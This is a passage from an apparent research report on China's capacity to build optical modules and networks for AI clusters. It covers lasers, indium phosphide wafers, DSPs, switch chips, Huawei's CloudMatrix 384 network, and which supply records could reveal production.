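Yuanjie's statements about its EMLs are harder to interpret. The company says they have passed customer certification and reached large-scale commercial use, but it also sells slower EMLs for telephone and broadband networks, and the claim may refer to those. For the 100G and 200G versions, the English text of its application describes "advancing the commercialization" as a near-term goal. The Chinese text states more directly that the commercial breakthrough is still to come.

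Two rankings by CIC indicate that Yuanjie's 2025 sales of EMLs of 100G and above were no more than about 10 million yuan. One ranking covers those EMLs together with CW lasers of at least 50 milliwatts, and the other covers only CW lasers for silicon photonics. Both put Yuanjie's revenue at 380 million yuan, to the nearest 10 million.

The same subtraction gives a rough figure for every large supplier, if both rankings define CW lasers the same way. Like Frost & Sullivan, CIC replaces competitors' names with letters, but its descriptions identify them.

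| Sales to outside customers, 2025 (million yuan) | CW lasers | EMLs of 100G and above |
|---|---|---|
| Lumentum (US) | 180 | 2,700 |
| Broadcom (US) | 280 | 1,600 |
| Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | 500 | 1,500 |
| Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | 80 | 620 |
| Coherent (US) | under 80 | 370–450 |
| Yuanjie (China) | 380 | under 10 |
| All others | 90–170 | 270–350 |
| World | 1,590 | 7,140 |

Even if every company among the "others" were Chinese, Chinese companies would have had only about 5% of the open market for fast EMLs. In CW lasers, Yuanjie alone had almost 24%, second to Sumitomo Electric. These figures exclude lasers a company makes for its own modules, which is why Coherent's share looks so small.

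Investment analysts reported in September 2025 that Yuanjie's 100G EML had passed a customer's tests, but others reported in June 2026 that several customers were still testing it. Both reports may be right, because each customer does its own tests. It seems that by mid-2026 at least one customer had approved the chip but large orders had not yet followed.

The 200G EML is at an earlier stage. Yuanjie had finished developing it by September 2025 and had begun customer tests by April 2026. The Taiwanese broker KGI (2026) claims that even among foreign companies, only Lumentum can ship 200G EMLs steadily in volume, and that Coherent has to buy from it. The claim about Lumentum may be too strong. KGI reports that 200G chips made up only 10% of Lumentum's EML revenue in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Ten percent of Lumentum's 2025 EML sales to other companies would be about $40 million,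 while CIC puts world sales of 200G EMLs that year at about $200 million, including chips that companies made for themselves. Other companies were probably making them too, unless CIC's estimate is much too high.

The gap matters more each year because the newest switch chips use 200-gigabit lanes. CIC forecasts that sales of 200G EMLs will reach $7.8 billion in 2030. China can still make 1.6T modules without a proven 200G EML if its module makers can obtain the silicon chip and the signal processor. Silicon photonics can reach the same speed with four CW lasers of 70 or 100 milliwatts, which Yuanjie already ships.

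### Other Chinese makers

Four Chinese companies are in the top ten of CIC's ranking for all laser chips, including those for telecommunications. Together they had 8.4% of world sales to outside customers in 2025, compared with 64% for the six American and Japanese companies on the list. Yuanjie ranks sixth with a share of 3.1%, so its rank overstates China's position.

The company close behind Yuanjie, with sales of 570 million yuan, is a private firm founded in Guangdong in 2004 that sells chips, optical components and transceivers. This description fits HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. If the match is right, Huawei's laser chip sales to other companies are already worth nearly as much as Yuanjie's. The ranking leaves out any lasers that go into Huawei's own equipment, which matter most for a Huawei cluster.

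The other two Chinese companies are in Hubei province and had sales of 290 million and 170 million yuan. Neither Sanan Optoelectronics, a large chipmaker in Xiamen, nor the module maker Accelink fits any of the ten descriptions. If CIC's ranking is complete, each sold less than 170 million yuan of laser chips to outside customers in 2025. Any outside sales of 100G EMLs by Sanan would therefore be less than 3% of the world market for fast EMLs. This limit is less informative about Accelink, which could use its lasers in its own modules.

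There is less public evidence about photodetectors. The larger of the two Hubei companies makes 10G, 25G and 50G lasers and detectors, and a Guangdong company that packages Yuanjie's lasers also makes detectors. Neither is clearly shipping detectors for lanes of 100 gigabits or more. Silicon photonics makes this less of an obstacle, since the silicon chip can include the detectors.

Some small optical parts around the laser are also imported. Yuanjie says that module makers often use expensive imported lenses to focus light into the fibre, and isolators, which often contain imported crystals, to keep reflected light out of the laser. It has changed the shape of its chips so that customers need fewer of both. This saves module makers only a little money, but each such change reduces the imports that an outsider could count.

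### Indium phosphide and equipment

Yuanjie says it can grow its own crystal layers without relying on outside suppliers of "epitaxy or wafer". It owns the MOCVD reactors that grow the layers, but it still buys the bare wafers they are grown on, along with gold, gases and the indium compound that feeds the reactors.

All five of Yuanjie's largest suppliers in 2025 were Chinese. One, a semiconductor materials company in Beijing, has sold it wafers since 2015. Another, in Shaanxi, supplies wafers and components but mainly sells power electronics. It may be a distributor, in which case its wafers could have come from anywhere. The five companies accounted for only 48% of Yuanjie's purchases, and Yuanjie also has suppliers in Europe and Japan. The supplier list is therefore weak evidence that Yuanjie's materials are Chinese.

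China depends on other countries for some of the best wafers, while American laser makers depend on China for indium phosphide, which is subject to Chinese export controls. TrendForce reports that a subsidiary of Yunnan Germanium plans to spend 189 million yuan to add capacity for 450,000 four-inch wafers a year, partly to reduce China's reliance on imported high-end material. If the plan succeeds and the wafers are good enough for fast lasers, China would need fewer imports, while American companies would still need Chinese supplies. The number of wafers alone is not enough to judge their quality, because a wafer that is adequate for a cheap broadband laser may have too many defects for an EML.

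Indium phosphide wafers are already scarce. KGI expects the shortage to strengthen the companies that make EMLs, which can choose their customers and raise prices. Chinese module makers without a domestic EML depend on these suppliers, which gives them another reason to choose CW lasers. CW lasers also need indium phosphide, but each module uses half as many of them as it would EMLs.

A monitor could try to follow wafers instead of lasers, but the trade is very small in value. In 2025, Yuanjie sold 53 million lasers but spent less than 30 million yuan (about $4 million) with the two wafer suppliers among its top five suppliers, and some of that was for other components. Wafers also go into broadband and telephone equipment, so a monitor can't tell from a shipment whether the final user is a data center. Yuanjie keeps about two months of materials in stock, and a larger reserve would be cheap,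 so a sudden halt in wafer imports might take months to affect the supply of modules.

Production equipment is a slower but longer-lasting clue to laser output. A laser factory needs MOCVD reactors, electron-beam machines for the gratings, and test systems. Yuanjie does not say who makes its equipment, but it warns investors that foreign export controls could prevent it from buying or using advanced machines, which suggests that at least some are foreign. A foreign equipment maker would know how many reactors it had sold to Chinese laser companies and roughly how many wafers each could process. Those figures would give an estimate of the machines' maximum output that held for years after the sale, but they would not show how many of the lasers stayed in China.

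## Company and teardown records: China's progress on signal processors

American companies design most of the DSPs in fast modules, including the modules that Chinese companies build, and TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. Chinese suppliers have made more progress with the analog chips around the DSP, and at least one says it makes them in volume for 100-gigabit lanes. Product and supplier lists often leave out who designed the DSP, so it is harder to tell whether any Chinese designer supplies DSPs of that speed in volume. Chinese companies also make modules without DSPs, so a DSP shortage would slow a Chinese cluster but not necessarily stop it.

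### What the DSP does

Fast modules use four levels of brightness instead of two, a scheme called PAM4, so each pulse of light carries two bits. A 100G lane sends 53.125 billion pulses a second and a 200G lane sends 106.25 billion. The resulting bit rates are slightly higher than the nominal 100 and 200 gigabits a second, and the surplus mostly carries error correction. At the higher speed, a pulse lasts 9.4 trillionths of a second. The gap between neighbouring levels is a third of what it would be with two levels, so a much smaller disturbance can cause the receiver to mistake one level for another.

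When a signal arrives, converters in the DSP measure its voltage at least once per pulse and turn it into a number. A single converter would be too slow, so the chip has many that take turns. The DSP then removes the blur between pulses, which engineers call equalization. Suppose 30% of each pulse spills into the next one. If sₙ is the pulse sent and xₙ is the measurement, then xₙ = sₙ + 0.3sₙ₋₁. Subtracting 0.3 of the previous measurement gives:

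xₙ − 0.3xₙ₋₁ = sₙ − 0.09sₙ₋₂

The interference has fallen from 30% to 9%. Adding 0.09 of the measurement from two pulses earlier reduces it to 2.7%. Each such term, called a tap, requires another multiplication per pulse and adds a little noise. A real DSP uses many taps and keeps adjusting their weights as conditions change.

The DSP also detects when each pulse in the signal begins and ends. It then sends the data on with a fresh clock, so small timing errors do not build up along the path. When the DSP transmits, another set of converters turns the numbers back into voltages.

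Some values will still be wrong, so the link uses an error-correcting code. The usual code adds 30 ten-bit check blocks to every 514 blocks of data, enough to repair up to 15 damaged blocks. The switch or server chips at the two ends normally apply this code, and a DSP for 200G lanes can add a second, shorter code for the fibre.

### Power and the manufacturing process

Doubling the lane speed doubles the number of pulses the DSP must process each second. The chip also needs more taps, because shorter pulses blur into more of their neighbours. This arithmetic produces heat inside a small metal case. Newer manufacturing processes make smaller transistors, which take less energy to switch. The 800G DSPs now in use are mostly made on 7- and 5-nanometre processes, and the newest 1.6T chips are made on 3-nanometre processes.

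bepresearch, in *The Quiet Architect*, an investor newsletter, credits Marvell's 3-nanometre Ara chip with cutting the power of a 1.6T module by more than 20%. If the DSP uses half of the module's power and nothing else changed, the DSP itself must use about 40% less. Counterpoint Research reports that Marvell's next 1.6T product, apparently for longer links, will use a 2-nanometre process.

Broadcom's newest DSP also uses 3 nanometres and handles 400 gigabits per lane, according to Burke (2026), in *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*. Broadcom announced the chip's availability in March 2026, but Liu (2026), in *Broadcom to mass-produce 400G single-lane PAM4 DSP by 2027*, dates mass production later, so even an established designer can announce a chip many months before supplying it in volume.

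### Who supplies Chinese module makers

Marvell has roughly 70% of the optical DSP market, by bepresearch's estimate. It gained much of this share by buying Inphi, which SemiAnalysis describes as the leader in DSPs, amplifiers and drivers. Broadcom is its main rival, and the American companies MaxLinear and Credo are smaller competitors. LightCounting reported in 2024 that MaxLinear had chosen Samsung to make its 1.6T chip, while its competitors used TSMC. An order for DSPs therefore leaves records at both the designer and the foundry, neither of which is in mainland China.

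Supplier lists often don't make clear who designed a module's DSP. The small module maker that commissioned Frost & Sullivan's ranking sells its fast modules mainly to Chinese internet companies, so its purchases are more relevant to Chinese clusters than Innolight's. In 2025 it made 43% of its purchases from two companies in New Taipei City, a distributor and a company that develops and markets integrated circuits. It also bought "electrical chips" from a components supplier in Hong Kong and a trading company in Shandong. If some of these chips were American DSPs, the designer's sales records might show only a distributor as the customer.

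The DSP is expensive enough to matter in a company's accounts. *AI算力需求快速增长 光模块企业上半年业绩亮眼* (张, 2026) cites a LightCounting forecast of over $2 billion in 2026 sales of chipsets for 1.6T modules and a Citi forecast of 22 million such modules. Together, these forecasts imply about $90 of chips per module, or about $200 if only 10 million modules are sold, the minimum in Cignal AI's forecast. The four CW lasers in the same module would cost about $12.50 at Yuanjie's average 2025 price, so a large purchase of DSPs would be much harder to hide than one of lasers.

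Liu (2026), in *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*, reports that Marvell has proposed to buy Lumentum and asks whether module makers will move their DSP orders. They may have a reason to, because the merger would leave some Chinese module makers dependent on one competitor for both their DSPs and their EMLs. Broadcom would be the obvious alternative, but a Chinese designer with a proven chip would also benefit. For a monitor, the merger would put the sales records for two important parts in one company.

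### Which export rules apply

The main US controls on advanced chips cover accelerators and limit their arithmetic performance. The October 2023 version sets a threshold of 4,800 for "total processing performance", which is twice the trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand.

By a rough calculation, a 1.6T DSP falls well below this threshold. It has eight receivers facing the fibre and eight facing the switch, each handling 106 billion pulses a second. If each receiver has 30 taps, which is a guess for illustration, the chip would do about 51 trillion operations a second. At eight bits, its score would be about 816 (2 × 51 × 8). The threshold therefore does not stop American companies from selling DSPs to ordinary Chinese module makers.

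Restrictions on particular customers matter more. The US Commerce Department put Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon on its Entity List in 2019, so American companies need a licence to sell to them. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign foundries that use American technology, which cut HiSilicon off from TSMC.

Chinese designers other than Huawei could in principle still use TSMC to make DSPs. A January 2025 rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted accelerator, but a foundry or an approved packaging company can rebut this by confirming that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A DSP should have far fewer transistors than that.

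DoNews' *万亿Marvell背后*, a Chinese technology column from June 2026, argues that no specific ban covers module assembly, although controls apply to some materials for optical chips and to precision packaging equipment.

### HiSilicon and the independent designers

Huawei's HiSilicon has relevant experience. Cignal AI's *Uncovering Who Uses Which DSP, and Which DSP Vendors Ship the Most* lists Huawei among the equipment makers that control their own DSPs for coherent optics. Coherent links carry data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness, mostly over long distances. Like the DSPs in data-center modules, coherent DSPs need fast converters and a great deal of equalization. However, data-center modules have a much tighter power limit and sell in far larger numbers, so success in coherent optics is only partial evidence of success in data centers.

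A distributor lists a HiSilicon 400G module with a reach of 2 km and a maximum power of 12 watts. The module converts eight electrical lanes of 50 gigabits per second into four optical lanes of 100 gigabits per second, so it must contain a chip that merges the lanes in pairs, almost certainly a DSP. The product description does not identify the chip's designer, process or foundry. HiSilicon might have designed the chip itself, or bought a foreign one under licence or before the restrictions.

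If HiSilicon makes new DSPs, the most likely foundry is SMIC, which has made 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones since 2023. A 1.6T DSP made on that older process would run hot, but foreign companies have used the same generation for 400G and 800G chips. Factory capacity may be a more serious problem, because Huawei also needs SMIC's advanced production lines for its Ascend chips. Each Ascend chip uses 18 modules, so Huawei would need 18 DSPs per chip if every module had one. Its use of linear-drive modules, which have no DSP, therefore makes sense for saving factory capacity as well as power.

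Independent designers may have access to better manufacturing processes than Huawei, but they have to persuade module makers to replace a chip that already works. As with lasers, a company can call its product "commercial" long before it receives large orders. Claims of an 800G DSP should also state the lane speed, since sixteen lanes of 50 gigabits per second are much easier to handle than eight of 100.

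A teardown, in which an engineer opens the module and examines the bare chip under a microscope, could settle part of the question. Markings and layout can identify the designer, and transistor dimensions indicate the process and sometimes the foundry. A single module proves only that somebody used the chip once. Finding the same chip in modules from several makers, with production dates many months apart, would be good evidence of regular supply.

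The best public evidence of how many DSPs a designer sells would be a prospectus that broke down its DSP sales by lane speed, as Yuanjie's does for broad types of laser. The evidence would be stronger if a module maker's supplier list matched it. At $90 to $200 per module, a million 1.6T chipsets would bring in $90 million to $200 million, which should be easy to see in a small chip company's accounts. A fall in DSP imports would be much weaker evidence, because module makers might be using up stocks or building modules without DSPs.

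### Driver and amplifier chips

A driver amplifies the DSP's output enough to operate the modulator. Both the driver and the transimpedance amplifier on the receiving side must keep the four signal levels evenly spaced. Many of these analog chips use older, specialised processes, so Chinese designers depend less on the most advanced foundries for them.

Zhongsheng Microelectronics, a Chinese designer of both types, told *Shanghai Securities News* in September 2026 that all its products for 100G lanes were in mass production, mainly for 800G modules. Customers were still testing its chips for 200G lanes. The company gave no quantities, so its statement is evidence of commercial supply but not of a large market share.

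American designers are building laser drivers and amplifiers into the DSP. Marvell's *PAM Optical DSPs* lists such chips, and Futurum's *Marvell Fortifies Cloud Data Center Networking Portfolio* reports that an earlier one, for 50G lanes, reduced power by up to 25%. A module maker that buys such a DSP may not need a separate Chinese driver or amplifier, though linear-drive modules still need separate ones.

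### Building without a leading DSP

Removing the DSP from a module could save up to about half of the module's power, though the remaining analog chips may have to work harder. The switch or server chip then has to correct the combined distortion from the circuit boards, both modules and the fibre, so a module that works with one switch may fail with another. Lightwave's *InnoLight Technology*, a product description, cites these compatibility problems as the reason these linear-drive modules are hard to deploy in volume. Huawei can reduce the problem by designing the equipment at both ends.

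Chinese companies already make linear-drive modules for sale. Huagong had begun delivering 800G versions from its overseas factories by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Huagong Technology* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *深圳光博會驚艷…1.6T躍主角 產業鏈新一輪產品迭代來了* reports that Huagong also displayed 1.6T modules with a full DSP, with a DSP only on the sending side, and with no DSP, but a trade fair display does not show which versions customers are buying.

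Some designs compromise by using fewer or smaller DSPs rather than eliminating them. Innolight has an 800G optical cable with a DSP only on the sending side. Gigalight (2026), a Chinese module maker, offers an 800G module with four DSP lanes instead of eight. It draws less than 12.5 watts, about 20% below its conventional equivalent, and reaches 500 m. The short-range optical cables in Gigalight's product catalogue *2026 AI&DC 互连设计新希望* (2026) save about 30% but reach only 30 to 50 m.

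China could also use a larger number of slower modules. Two of HiSilicon's 400G modules would draw up to 24 watts, compared with less than 16 watts for one of Gigalight's 800G modules with a similar reach. Replacing one 1.6T module would take four of the 400G modules, which would draw up to 48 watts, compared with about 30 watts in NVIDIA's example. The slower modules also need more fibres and switch ports, and a large cluster might need another tier of switches.

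A third option is to make a fast DSP on an older process. In its published comparisons, TSMC claims that its 5-nanometre process uses about 30% less power than its 7-nanometre process at the same speed, and that its 3-nanometre process uses another 25–30% less. Moving a design from 3 nanometres back to 7 would therefore roughly double its power. If a 3-nanometre DSP used 15 of a module's 30 watts, switching to a 7-nanometre version would raise the module's total to about 45 watts.

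In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with six modules each, the extra 15 watts per module would add 9 megawatts, or about 9% of the accelerators' consumption if each draws a kilowatt. A government that wanted the cluster badly enough could pay for this electricity. Cooling a 45-watt module would be harder and might require liquid cooling.

A module with no foreign chips looks possible at 100 gigabits per lane. Yuanjie sells the CW lasers, and Zhongsheng makes drivers and amplifiers. The small module maker with the Taiwanese suppliers says it began mass production of modules with its own silicon photonics chips in 2025, working with Chinese chip factories, and has sold them to several large Chinese cloud companies. A linear-drive module built from these parts would not appear in foreign DSP companies' sales records, but it would still need a switch chip good enough to correct its signals.

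## Specifications and deployed systems: China's own switch chips

The fastest switch chip that a Chinese designer is known to sell in volume handles 25.6 terabits per second, a quarter of the throughput of the newest American chips. China can still build a large cluster with slower chips, but the network needs more switches and often more modules. Huawei already runs systems of 384 accelerators on its own switching network. Most other Chinese makers of fast switches probably still depend on foreign chips, though the public evidence is indirect.

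### What a switch chip does

Data reaches a switch chip in packets, each with a header that gives its destination. The chip looks up the exit port for that destination in a table. If several packets need the same port at once, the chip stores some of them in a buffer until the port is free. When the buffer fills, the chip has to drop packets or signal the senders to pause, and thousands of accelerators may then wait for one late message.

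As with modules, a switch chip's throughput is the number of lanes times the speed of each, so 256 lanes of 100 gigabits per second make 25.6 terabits per second. If every packet were as short as Ethernet (the usual data-center standard) allows, such a chip would have to forward 38 billion packets a second. More lanes take up more of the chip's edge, and faster lanes need the same kind of signal correction that a DSP performs. Newer manufacturing processes make it easier to add lanes and to make them faster.

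IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric* (2026) argues that the leading switch chips now have equal bandwidth, so their designers compete on how predictably the slowest messages arrive. A Chinese chip could therefore match an American one in bandwidth and still leave accelerators idle more often.

### Port count and the size of a network

The same throughput can be split among many slow ports or fewer fast ones. NADDOD (2026), a networking vendor, sells two switches that each have a throughput of 102.4 terabits per second. Their model names suggest that one has 128 ports and the other 64, which would fit port speeds of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, respectively.

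Switches with more ports can connect a larger network with fewer tiers. In a two-tier network without bottlenecks, each lower switch uses half of its k ports for endpoints, such as accelerators, and the other half to link to the upper switches, one port per switch. Each upper switch also has k ports, so it can connect to k lower switches. With k/2 endpoints on each lower switch, the network joins up to k²/2 endpoints. That is 2,048 endpoints with 64-port switches and 8,192 with 128-port switches, so doubling the ports quadruples the maximum size of the network.

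A third tier raises the limit to k³/4 endpoints but adds switches and links. Each endpoint requires three switch ports in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one, and the number of switches is the total number of ports divided by k. The table shows the results for 8,192 endpoints with 800-gigabit ports, assuming one chip in each switch and a module at both ends of every link.

| Switch chip (terabits per second) | Ports at 800 gigabits | Two-tier limit (endpoints) | Tiers for 8,192 endpoints | Switch chips | Modules |
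|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 | 128 | 8,192 | 2 | 192 | 32,768 |
| 51.2 | 64 | 2,048 | 3 | 640 | 49,152 |
| 25.6 | 32 | 512 | 3 | 1,280 | 49,152 |

The 25.6-terabit chip can only just connect 8,192 endpoints in three tiers. The network needs nearly seven times as many switch chips as the fastest design and 50% more modules. Its longest path crosses five switches instead of three, which adds delay and more points where faults can occur.

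Builders can use fewer switches by halving the port speed to 400 gigabits per second, which gives the slow chip 64 ports. A network of 8,192 endpoints then needs only 640 switches, and three tiers can connect up to 65,536 endpoints, but each accelerator gets half the bandwidth.

A builder can also split each 800-gigabit connection into eight parts and send each part through its own network. If the 25.6-terabit chip can run its 256 lanes as separate ports, each network needs only two tiers, and together they use 768 switches. The module count could fall back to 32,768, but the fibre wiring becomes much more complicated. A monitor therefore cannot assume that slower Chinese switches always require more modules.

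### Chips within a system and between systems

Scale-up and scale-out networks usually need different switch chips. Nvidia uses its NVSwitch chips for scale-up and chips such as its Spectrum Ethernet line for scale-out. A scale-up network gives each accelerator much more bandwidth than a scale-out network does and lets it read other chips' memory directly.

Scale-up networks therefore use far more switch chips per accelerator. 陳's *輝達發佈AI交換晶片Spectrum-6* cites an estimate by the broker Kaiyuan Securities that Nvidia's NVL72 design has one switch chip for every two GPUs, compared with one for every 21 in traditional designs.

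Ethernet chips are starting to be used both within racks and between them. The Taiwanese maker Alpha Networks offers a 64-port switch for both uses, built on Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, according to 聯合新聞網's *佳世達集團、明泰進軍2026 OCP 展1.6T水冷交換機* (2026). If scale-up networks move to Ethernet, a Chinese designer of ordinary Ethernet chips could supply them without first developing a proprietary standard like Nvidia's.

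PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processors and its cards, can also link a few accelerators. 东吴证券's *Switch芯片研究框架（一）* (2025), a Chinese broker's report, names two domestic companies working on PCIe switches. Shudu Technology's PCIe 5.0 chip had reached customer trials and small batches by September 2025. Montage Technology was expanding into switches from retimers, which clean up signals along the way.

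A sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the NVLink connections in Nvidia's GB200 systems carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU. PCIe chips can replace imports inside ordinary servers, but their lower bandwidth makes them a poor substitute for NVSwitch.

### How far behind Chinese chips are

Broadcom has doubled the throughput of its Tomahawk chips about every three years. Centec, a designer in Suzhou, sells the fastest Chinese chip in the comparison.

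| Chip | Throughput (terabits per second) | Foundry and process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 | 25.6 | TSMC, 7 nm | Shipping since 2019 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 | TSMC, 5 nm | Shipping since 2022 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 | TSMC, 3 nm | Shipping since 2025 |
| Cisco Silicon One G300 | 102.4 | TSMC, 3 nm | Announced February 2026 |
| Nvidia Spectrum-6 | 102.4 | – | Full production by July 2026 |
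| Centec flagship | 25.6 | Undisclosed | Mass production by September 2025 |

Centec thus reached the same throughput about six years after Broadcom. The practical gap is somewhat smaller, because equipment makers take time to turn a new chip into a product. 聯合新聞網's *網通廠搶AIDC升級潮 啟碁、明泰、建漢年底搭上商機* reports that, among Taiwanese makers, Accton had begun shipping 1.6T switches, Alpha Networks was sending customers small quantities for testing, and WNC expected volume sales in 2027. Many new Western clusters will therefore still use 51.2-terabit chips.

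#### Centec

盛科通信's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of Centec's annual report, lists flagship chips of 12.8 and 25.6 terabits per second with ports of up to 800 gigabits. The other chips it names run at 2.4 terabits or less and suit telephone and office networks. Centec designs its chips but outsources their manufacture to a foundry it does not name, so the flagship chips are Chinese designs whose wafers may come from Taiwan.

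The accounts give little sign that many of the flagship chips went into AI clusters in 2025. Revenue rose by 69 million yuan, or 6.35%, to 1.15 billion yuan (about $162 million). If a 25.6-terabit chip sells for 20,000 yuan, which is a guess, the whole increase would pay for about 3,400 chips, enough for fewer than three of the 8,192-endpoint networks in the example above. Flagship sales could have been higher if sales of other products fell.

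Centec has also started licensing other companies to buy its chips directly from the manufacturers and resell them. Centec earns only a royalty on these chips, so its revenue understates the value of the chips that reach customers. A monitor checking a foundry's order book could also find the licensee's name instead of Centec's.

Centec's sales may soon grow faster. 张, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in *2025年报&2026年一季报点评*, note that the company's prepayments rose rapidly in the first quarter of 2026 and expect demand from large AI systems. 盛科通信 (2026) reports that operations used 122 million yuan of cash in that quarter, after generating 92 million a year earlier, while revenue grew by 11%. As with Innolight's payments for parts, the cause could be expected orders or stockpiling. The US Commerce Department added Centec to its Entity List in 2023.

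Centec can afford to keep trying. It lost 150 million yuan in 2025 and spent 59% of its revenue on research, but companies in the state-owned China Electronics group hold about 30% of its shares and China's national chip fund holds another 15%. In September 2026 it proposed to raise up to 4.8 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *挑戰博通！陸交換晶片龍頭定增募資超200億 加碼下一代晶片*. It would spend 3.3 billion yuan of this over four years on the main project, which is to develop chips for scale-up and scale-out networks. Those chips might arrive in about 2030, and if Broadcom keeps to its pace, it will have doubled the throughput of its own chips again by then.

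#### Huawei, ZTE and New H3C

Huawei designs switch chips for its own equipment and does not sell them to competitors, so it has less reason than Centec to publish specifications. Other equipment makers would hesitate to buy them anyway. Centec argues that switch makers avoid chips from a direct competitor because they would come to depend on it. Huawei's progress may therefore do little for the rest of the Chinese industry unless the government intervenes.

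ZTE (中兴通讯) makes similar claims in less detail. It advertises its own chipsets and fast connection standards in a company brochure, and its 2025 annual report lists an industry award for its "intelligent computing super node". The award and the general claim to have its own chipsets are not evidence of how fast ZTE's switch chips are or who manufactures them.

A switch's specification is weak evidence about Chinese chips. New H3C, for example, announced a 51.2-terabit switch in 2023, when no Chinese designer was selling a chip that fast to other companies. New H3C's own processors are mainly for routers, so the switch almost certainly used a foreign chip.

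### How Huawei connects 384 accelerators

CloudMatrix 384 is better evidence than any product announcement because Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow have described its network and measured its performance. According to Zuo and colleagues, each of its 48 servers holds eight Ascend accelerators, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. Each of these switch chips has 16 links to a second tier, which fills four racks of its own. The second tier has seven groups of 16 switch chips, and each chip has 48 ports, one for each server.

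The system therefore contains 336 first-tier switch chips (48 × 7) and 112 second-tier chips (7 × 16). That makes 448 chips for 384 accelerators, more than twice as many per accelerator as Kaiyuan gives for Nvidia's NVL72. The port count also limits the system to 384 accelerators, because a 48-port chip can connect at most 48 servers in this design, and each server holds eight accelerators. To build a bigger system, Huawei would need chips with more ports, a third tier or a different layout.

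The 5,376 links between the two tiers (336 × 16) help to settle how many modules the system needs. With a separate module at each end of every link, it would need 10,752, but Patel and colleagues count only 6,912 in total. If each 400G module carries two links, the scale-up network needs 5,376 modules, or 14 per accelerator, which matches the number in their subtitle. That leaves 1,536 modules, or four per accelerator, for the connections between systems.

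The same assumption gives a rough throughput for Huawei's chips. Two links share 400 gigabits per second, so each link carries about 200, and a second-tier chip with 48 links handles about 9.6 terabits per second. That is less than half the throughput of Centec's flagship. Huawei has built one of the largest scale-up systems in operation from hundreds of these modest switch chips.

The network seems to work well. Zuo and colleagues report that an accelerator loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with another server rather than within its own, and that this adds less than a microsecond of delay. They also ran the model DeepSeek-R1 with expert parallelism across 320 chip dies, which puts a heavy load on the network. Each accelerator produced 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported per Nvidia H800.

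The result is fairly strong evidence that the switch chips work well, because a bad network would have made this way of running the model very slow. However, Huawei has an interest in good results, and the H800 comparison involves different machines and conditions. The chips' use with linear-drive modules also suggests that their signal is clean enough to work without a DSP, at least at 400G.

CloudMatrix has two other networks. One links accelerators in different systems over Ethernet, and the other connects the system to storage and the rest of the data center. Both use widely adopted standards, so a buyer could build them with Broadcom switches even though the scale-up network is Huawei's own.

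### Later and larger systems

Huawei sells the same design to customers as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said in September 2025 that the company had deployed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers, including internet, telecommunications and manufacturing companies. If they were all full-sized, the systems would contain about 115,000 accelerators, 134,000 switch chips and two million modules.

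Most of Huawei's accelerators probably went into systems other than these 300. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Chan (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, attributes about half of domestic sales to Huawei, which would be roughly 825,000 chips. The 300 systems would account for about 14% of that total, though the comparison is rough because Huawei kept delivering systems after September. The remaining accelerators went into later SuperPoDs or smaller servers, and ordinary Ethernet switches from any vendor can link the smaller servers.

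Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to join 8,192 accelerators in 160 racks. Huawei announced it in September 2025 for delivery in the fourth quarter of 2026, which has just begun. Until customers run one, the design is evidence only of what Huawei intends to build. It far exceeds the 384-accelerator limit of a 48-port second tier, so a working Atlas 950 would be evidence of better switch chips or a new network layout.

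Soochow Securities (东吴证券) described 2026 as the first year of volume production for Chinese systems of this kind, and listed Alibaba's Panjiu and Sugon's scaleX640 alongside Huawei's. Alibaba's system has 128 accelerators per rack and Sugon's has 640. The broker expects Ethernet to become the main way to connect them, which would create a market for Centec's next chips.

Sugon, a supercomputer maker, has gone further than any company except Huawei in building a complete network. In December 2025 it presented a cluster of 16 scaleX640 systems with 10,240 accelerators in total, linked by a network called scaleFabric, which Sugon says uses domestic switch chips and network cards and runs at 400 gigabits per port. ScaleFabric competes with Nvidia's InfiniBand, a specialised alternative to Ethernet that many training clusters use. A cluster of this size would be a serious test of the switch chips,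 but Sugon's launch figures are weaker evidence than the detailed measurements for CloudMatrix.

Even less is public about the networks in some large domestic clusters. Chinese state television reported in September 2025 that a China Unicom data center in Qinghai would use about 23,000 Chinese accelerators, most of them from Alibaba. The accelerators' origin does not establish whose switches connect them, because a customer could meet a political demand for Chinese accelerators and still buy switches with Broadcom chips.

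### What a working cluster proves

CloudMatrix shows that a large AI system can run on a Chinese-designed scale-up network, at least when serving a model to users. Training requires more reliability, and a network of 100,000 accelerators has many more links that can fail than a single system of 384.

The fact that a system works is weaker evidence of where its parts came from. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's Ascend chips, though designed in China, have depended on wafers from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The switch chips could also have relied on foreign suppliers. As with Huawei's DSPs, SMIC is the most likely manufacturer, but only a teardown or a foundry record could confirm it.

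Switch chips made on SMIC's advanced production lines would compete with accelerators for capacity. Chan calls this capacity China's main short-term bottleneck, although Chinese foundries aim to increase advanced output fivefold within one to two years. Each CloudMatrix has 768 accelerator dies, two in each Ascend chip, and 448 switch chips. If a switch chip needs a third of the area of an accelerator die, which is also a guess, the switches take about a fifth as much silicon as the accelerators. Huawei might be able to avoid this competition by making the switch chips on an older process, because each handles only about 10 terabits.

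The number of deployed systems also gives only a minimum for how many chips were produced. Huawei must have obtained about 134,000 switch chips for its first 300 systems, but they could have come from a stockpile or from steady production. Repeated deliveries over several years would be much better evidence of a reliable supply.

### How much foreign switch silicon China still buys

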